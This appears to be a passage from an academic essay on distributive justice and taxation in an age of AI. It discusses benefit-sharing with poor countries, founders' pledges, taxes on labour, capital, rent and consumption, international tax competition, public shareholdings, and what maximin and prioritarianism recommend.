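An economist who takes states' motives as given would ask whether poor countries do better with the deal than without it. A legislature might approve spending on foreign clinics only if the spending also wins customers for domestic companies. A poor country may then be right to accept the deal, whether or not the legislators have acted justly.

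The recipient should also consider how dependent on the provider it will be in ten years. A health service that has organised its work around one foreign model would lose a lot if the model were suddenly withdrawn, so the provider can demand more later. The World Bank advises developing countries to buy AI from several countries and to make sure they can replace one provider without rebuilding the whole system. Competition between providers could help them do this, but Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. If each demands exclusive loyalty, a poor country cannot use one to bargain with the other.

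### The Anthropic founders' pledges

A few people have promised to share large gains before any rule requires them to. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

If the founders keep their pledges, they will do far more than the law requires, and in that respect they resemble the people Cohen hoped for. The pledges also bear on the developer's argument, because people who expect to give away most of their wealth evidently do not need to keep all of it to build advanced AI. But this is weak evidence that they would work for an ordinary income, since a founder with $10 billion who kept only a fifth would still have $2 billion. Running an important company may also be a strong reward in itself, and a founder can give away money without giving up the job.

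The founders' pledges do not bind other shareholders or rival companies, so they do not create a common standard. On Andrew Lister's view of reciprocity, a founder elsewhere might say that he has no duty to make a similar pledge until most of his competitors do. A public rule could remove this objection by setting the same terms for everyone. It could also give the intended recipients a say in how to spend the money, whereas a donor normally chooses both the cause and the method. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a claim to benefit, poor people should not have to depend on which founders happen to be generous.

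## Whether automation loosens the incentive constraint

Lawson's argument depended on people like surgeons and executives, whose extra work the poor would lose if taxes rose. If machines did most of that work, the poor would lose much less when surgeons worked fewer hours. The poor would depend instead on the people who finance the machines and on the states that compete to host them.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think that if AI and robots could replace human labour throughout production, redistribution would become easier in one way, because society would no longer have to encourage hard work and enterprise by letting people keep most of what they earn. But they expect capital to become even harder to tax. No country has such an economy yet. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews the evidence on AI and jobs and finds it mixed, with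 losses in some places, growth in skilled work in others, and small effects on pay and hours in the first years of chatbots.

### Taxing work when little income comes from work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate how much a government could raise from labour as capital's share of income grows. In their model, the tax rate that collects the most is:

t = 1/(1 + e(1 − α))

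Here e measures how strongly people's working hours respond to the share of pay they keep, and α is capital's share of income. The factor 1 − α appears because when people work less, each remaining hour has more machinery behind it, so wages rise and make up for part of the lost tax. With e = 0.3 and a capital share of one third, the best rate is 83 per cent and brings in 56 per cent of output. If capital's share rises to 90 per cent, the best rate is 97 per cent, so incentives hardly limit the tax on work. But the tax then brings in less than 10 per cent of output, because wages are only a tenth of output.

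Capital's share of income in rich countries has usually been between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel explain that a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so capital earns less as it accumulates, while wages rise because hands are scarce. If robots can swing the hammers, extra capital can keep earning returns, and wages need not keep up.

### Labour, capital and rent

A flat tax on one kind of income collects the most revenue at this rate:

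t = 1/(1 + e)

This is the earlier formula for top incomes, with no threshold (so a equals 1) and no weight on the taxpayers' own losses. It leaves out Korinek and Lockwood's adjustment for rising wages. The elasticities in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Type of income | Elasticity | Rate that collects the most |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.3 | 77% |
| Capital that can leave, taxed by one state | 1 | 50% |
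| The same capital, taxed by states jointly | 0.25 | 80% |
| Pure economic rent | 0 | Up to 100% |

Taxing rent, such as the AI project's proceeds above $60 billion, does not discourage anything. Land is the standard example, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. Trammell and Patel doubt that natural resources could pay for much redistribution, since they earn only about 5 per cent of world income, which is the most a tax on them could take. Taxing the monopoly profits of AI companies might raise more.

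A government often cannot tell rent from an ordinary return on investment, so it has to tax both at the same rate. Suppose a quarter of a state's taxable income is rent and the rest comes from capital that can leave. The best single rate is then 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if none is rent. The government collects more at 67 per cent than it would at 50, but it drives away more capital than if it could tax the rent separately.

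### How states constrain one another

Part of the constraint on each state comes from other states' choices. Suppose there are many states, and each would host $100 billion of capital income if no state taxed it. Suppose also that when a state taxes capital more heavily, a quarter of the response comes from people saving less and three quarters from investment moving to other states. The table shows what one state collects.

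| Tax rates | Revenue for this state |
|---|---|
| Every state charges 50% | $42 billion |
| Every state charges 80% | $53 billion |
| This state charges 80% and the others 50% | $27 billion |
| This state charges 50% and the others 80% | $84 billion |

All the states are better off if they all charge 80 per cent than if they all charge 50, but each one collects more by charging 50 per cent, whatever the others do. A finance minister acting alone is therefore right that a higher rate would lose money, though only because other states would accept the capital.

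Automation may make the competition fiercer. Investors mostly move capital by building new equipment elsewhere rather than shipping old equipment. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who starts putting all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but after only one year if it earns 100 per cent. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers. If these changes raised a single state's elasticity from 1 to 2, its best rate would fall from 50 to 33 per cent.

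Large countries can pressure today's tax havens because havens have few workers and small economies. A haven with many robots might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help states monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

Governments have already tried to limit tax competition. In 2021, 137 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of multinational companies with revenue of at least €750 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries’ Tax* (2026). In January 2026, after objections from the Trump administration, the participating countries exempted companies headquartered in the United States from key parts of the agreement. The US Treasury said these companies would face only American minimum taxes, according to Hürriyet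 Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the weakened agreement better than abandoning it.

The agreement shows that states can coordinate, but at a rate far below the 80 per cent in the example. The exemption also benefits the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. An American official who warned that taxing AI profits would only drive investment abroad would have to explain why the United States resisted a rule against such tax competition. The official could point to America's own minimum taxes, though how convincing that is would depend on how strict they are.

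### Saving less instead of leaving

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that a global tax on capital would stop it from fleeing but would not stop people from saving less. If savers want 4 per cent a year after tax, a machine must earn 8 per cent before a 50 per cent tax on returns, and nobody builds machines that would earn 5 or 6. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. The more easily machines replace workers, the more capital disappears when its cost rises. According to Albrecht, the conditions that would let owners of capital grow very rich therefore also make taxing them costly.

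A simple calculation with the production function that Korinek and Lockwood use indicates roughly how large the problem is. Suppose output is 100 without the tax, the workforce is fixed, equipment never wears out, and savers always require the same after-tax return. The table shows the long-run effect of a 50 per cent tax on capital income if workers receive all the revenue.

| Capital's share of income | Output with the tax | Workers' income without the tax | Workers' income with the tax | Rate that collects the most |
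|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 71 | 67 | 59 | 67% |
| 70% | 20 | 30 | 13 | 30% |

Workers lose in both cases, and far more when capital's share is larger. On these assumptions, the joint elasticity of 0.25 in the earlier example is too low. It would be 0.5 with a capital share of one third and 2.3 with a share of 70 per cent, so automation would tighten the constraint even on states that cooperated perfectly.

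However, the assumption about savers is extreme. Korinek and Lockwood consider a future in which a few owners of AI are so rich that they have little desire to consume more. They would have little reason to save less after a tax rise, because they would not want to spend the money. The joint elasticity would then be low, and most of the constraint would come from competition between states.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes as labour's share falls. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share of spending today as in twenty years, so it does not discourage saving. For the same reason, they would tax AI services when households buy them, but not the chips that companies use in production. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would add about 37.5 per cent to prices.

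Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would avoid most of the harm to saving. They object that it would leave ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, in very few hands. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi reports economist Tom Holden's reply that only inequality in consumption matters. That reply is persuasive only if a political system can stop very rich people from using their wealth to change the tax.

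### Taxing a model after someone has built it

Once a company has built a model, taxing its profits cannot undo the investment. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, describes the difficulty this creates for governments, which are always somewhere between two situations. Before anyone has saved or grown rich, the best tax rate on capital is zero, according to a well-known theorem. If nobody will ever save again, the best rate is generally 100 per cent, because a tax cannot change past decisions.

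Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build and then earns $15 billion, and investors will build it only if they can keep at least $12 billion. If the government announces a 20 per cent tax on the earnings, investors build the model and the government collects $3 billion. Once the model exists, the government could take the whole $15 billion, but investors would not build another. If investors would otherwise build one model a year, a government that cared only about revenue during its four-year term would collect $12 billion by keeping to the announced tax and $15 billion by taking everything the first model earns. Investors who foresee this may not build even the first model.

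Korinek and Lockwood warn that a company's high profits may be only quasi-rents, which look like rent after an investment has succeeded but were needed to attract the investment. The opportunity to tax existing hardware also passes quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so about half their value is left after two years. Consumption taxes also have a timing problem, because an unexpected increase reduces what people can buy with money they have already saved.

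A cash-flow tax deals with part of the problem. It lets investors deduct the full cost of a project at once and then taxes the proceeds at the same rate. At 50 per cent, investors in the $10 billion model save $5 billion in other taxes when they build it and pay $7.5 billion when it earns $15 billion. They put in $5 billion of their own and get back $7.5 billion, the same 50 per cent gain as without the tax. The government nets $2.5 billion. This works only if the government also shares the losses on failed projects and investors trust it not to raise the rate after they have claimed the deduction.

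### Taxes, public shareholdings and dividends

A government that pays half the cost of a project and owns half of it is in the same position as one that levies a 50 per cent cash-flow tax. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that public ownership of capital is equivalent to a capital tax that exempts new investment.

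Whether public shareholding discourages investment depends largely on how the government gets its shares. If it buys them at the market price, investors lose nothing and have no reason to build less. But the price already includes the profits that investors expect, so the public gains only if the shares do better than the money would have done elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz propose that companies hand over shares in return for government aid, or when they build on publicly funded research. If a government confiscates shares, it creates the same fear as a surprise tax. Korinek and Lockwood also value public shareholdings as insurance, since the shares would probably gain value if automation destroyed the revenue from taxing work.

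The effect of a citizens' dividend on investors depends on where the money comes from. Alaska, for example, pays its residents from a fund built up with oil revenue. An equal payment does not shrink when someone earns more, so it does not reduce the reward for extra work. Some people will still work less once they have another income, which matters while society needs their work. In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz favoured creating jobs for everyone able and willing to work, but thought a basic income might make sense if labour truly became redundant.

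| Measure | Effect on incentives | Who benefits abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital income | Discourages saving, and drives investment away if one state acts alone | Nobody, unless the state that collects it sends money |
| Constant tax on consumption | Does not discourage saving, but discourages work | A poor country can levy its own, but its residents pay most of it |
| Tax on rent | None, if the government identifies rent correctly | Other countries only if states agree to divide the revenue |
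| Shares bought at the market price | None for investors | Any country whose own fund can afford them |
| Equal dividend to citizens | Some recipients may work less | Usually nobody |

Shares are the only measure in the table that would let a poor country claim part of foreign AI profits without another state's agreement. But poor countries have little money to buy them, and much of a successful company's growth may happen before the public can invest. Trammell and Patel report that the proportion of American corporate capital in privately held firms has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

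Poor countries may also lose their best route to growth. South Korea and other East Asian countries began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and Korinek and Stiglitz fear that automation will stop others from doing the same. They insist that a universal basic income should cover everyone in the world, not only those born in countries that can afford it. But the shared fund they propose would belong to the people of one nation, so it would not meet that standard.

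Korinek and Stiglitz also make international proposals. States could divide a multinational company's worldwide profits among themselves by a formula and each tax its share. A formula based only on sales would favour countries whose residents spend more. They would also let developing countries use new technology free before its patents expire in rich ones. Innovators earn most of their return in rich countries, so they would lose little and have almost as much reason to innovate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that everyone should benefit from advanced technology, and this is easiest to achieve when, as here, sharing the technology barely weakens incentives. But weaker patents would not help developing countries if a company keeps its AI methods secret instead of patenting them.

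### What investors could say for themselves

If automation means that investors rather than workers need incentives, some of the best defences of incentive pay no longer apply. A surgeon who works longer gives up sleep and time with her family, but someone who leaves $1 billion invested for another year may give up nothing she would notice. Casal's concern for a free choice of occupation does not justify a higher return for the investor either, since a lower return on her shares does not push her into any job.

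If a tax lowers the return on savings, a nurse saving for retirement has a better reason to invest less than a billionaire does, because she may reasonably decide to spend more while she is young. An egalitarian could exempt modest savings and still ask the billionaire why she would invest less. Narveson's defence would remain available to the billionaire, because a right to bargain over one's labour could extend to what one buys with the proceeds. So automation could make the incentive constraint on governments tighter than it is now, even though most of the people responsible for it would have a weaker justification.

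### What maximin and prioritarianism recommend

The incentive constraint could weaken because most AI income is rent, or because states coordinate their taxes on capital and saving hardly falls. In either case, maximin and prioritarianism would recommend much the same high taxes on the rich, as they did for top earners whose income responds little to tax rates.

Maximin and prioritarianism differ more if the incentive constraint has only moved to investors and states. Suppose capital's share of income is 70 per cent, savers respond as in Albrecht's argument, and a government can tax only capital income. People who cannot work live entirely on the revenue, so maximin requires the rate that raises the most, 30 per cent. A prioritarian also counts the wages that workers lose and usually chooses a lower rate, unless there are many people without work or they are very badly off. If the government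 can tax consumption, both principles give it reason to use that tax first.

The principles also differ on how long people should wait for the gains. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which AI systems own all the capital and use part of it for their own purposes, while people live on what governments collect. Each year the government must decide how much capital to take and how much to leave to grow. If the capital would grow by 20 per cent a year untaxed, a government that maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's consumption and discounts the future by 4 per cent a year should take 4 per cent of the capital annually. Another of their formulas, in which extra consumption loses value faster, gives 11 per cent.

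Maximin, applied to people living in different years, implies a tax of 17 per cent. At that rate the capital never grows, and consumption is the same every year. Under the 4 per cent tax, consumption in the first year is less than a quarter of the maximin level, but it passes that level after about ten years. Rawls had a separate principle for saving between generations, so he would not have had to accept the maximin result. A prioritarian faces the opposite difficulty, because the lower the discount rate, the less the government should take now. With a discount rate of zero, consumption would be put off forever under the logarithmic formula.

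An economy that rich might not need high taxes to end poverty. Zvi argues that a very small tax could support everyone in comfort, provided that people keep control of the government and the AI systems. If average world income reached $1 million a year, a 2 per cent tax would fund a payment of $20,000 a year to every person. A prioritarian might then see little urgency in raising the tax further. Maximin would still favour any increase that made the worst off even slightly richer, however comfortable they already were.

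Under either principle, other states' refusal to join a common tax is no reason for a willing state to spend its revenue only at home. Under maximin, that state should set the rate that raises the most revenue when it taxes alone, which is lower than the common rate would be, and send the money to the worst-off people, wherever they live. A prioritarian would also send most of the money abroad, unless it would do much more good at home.
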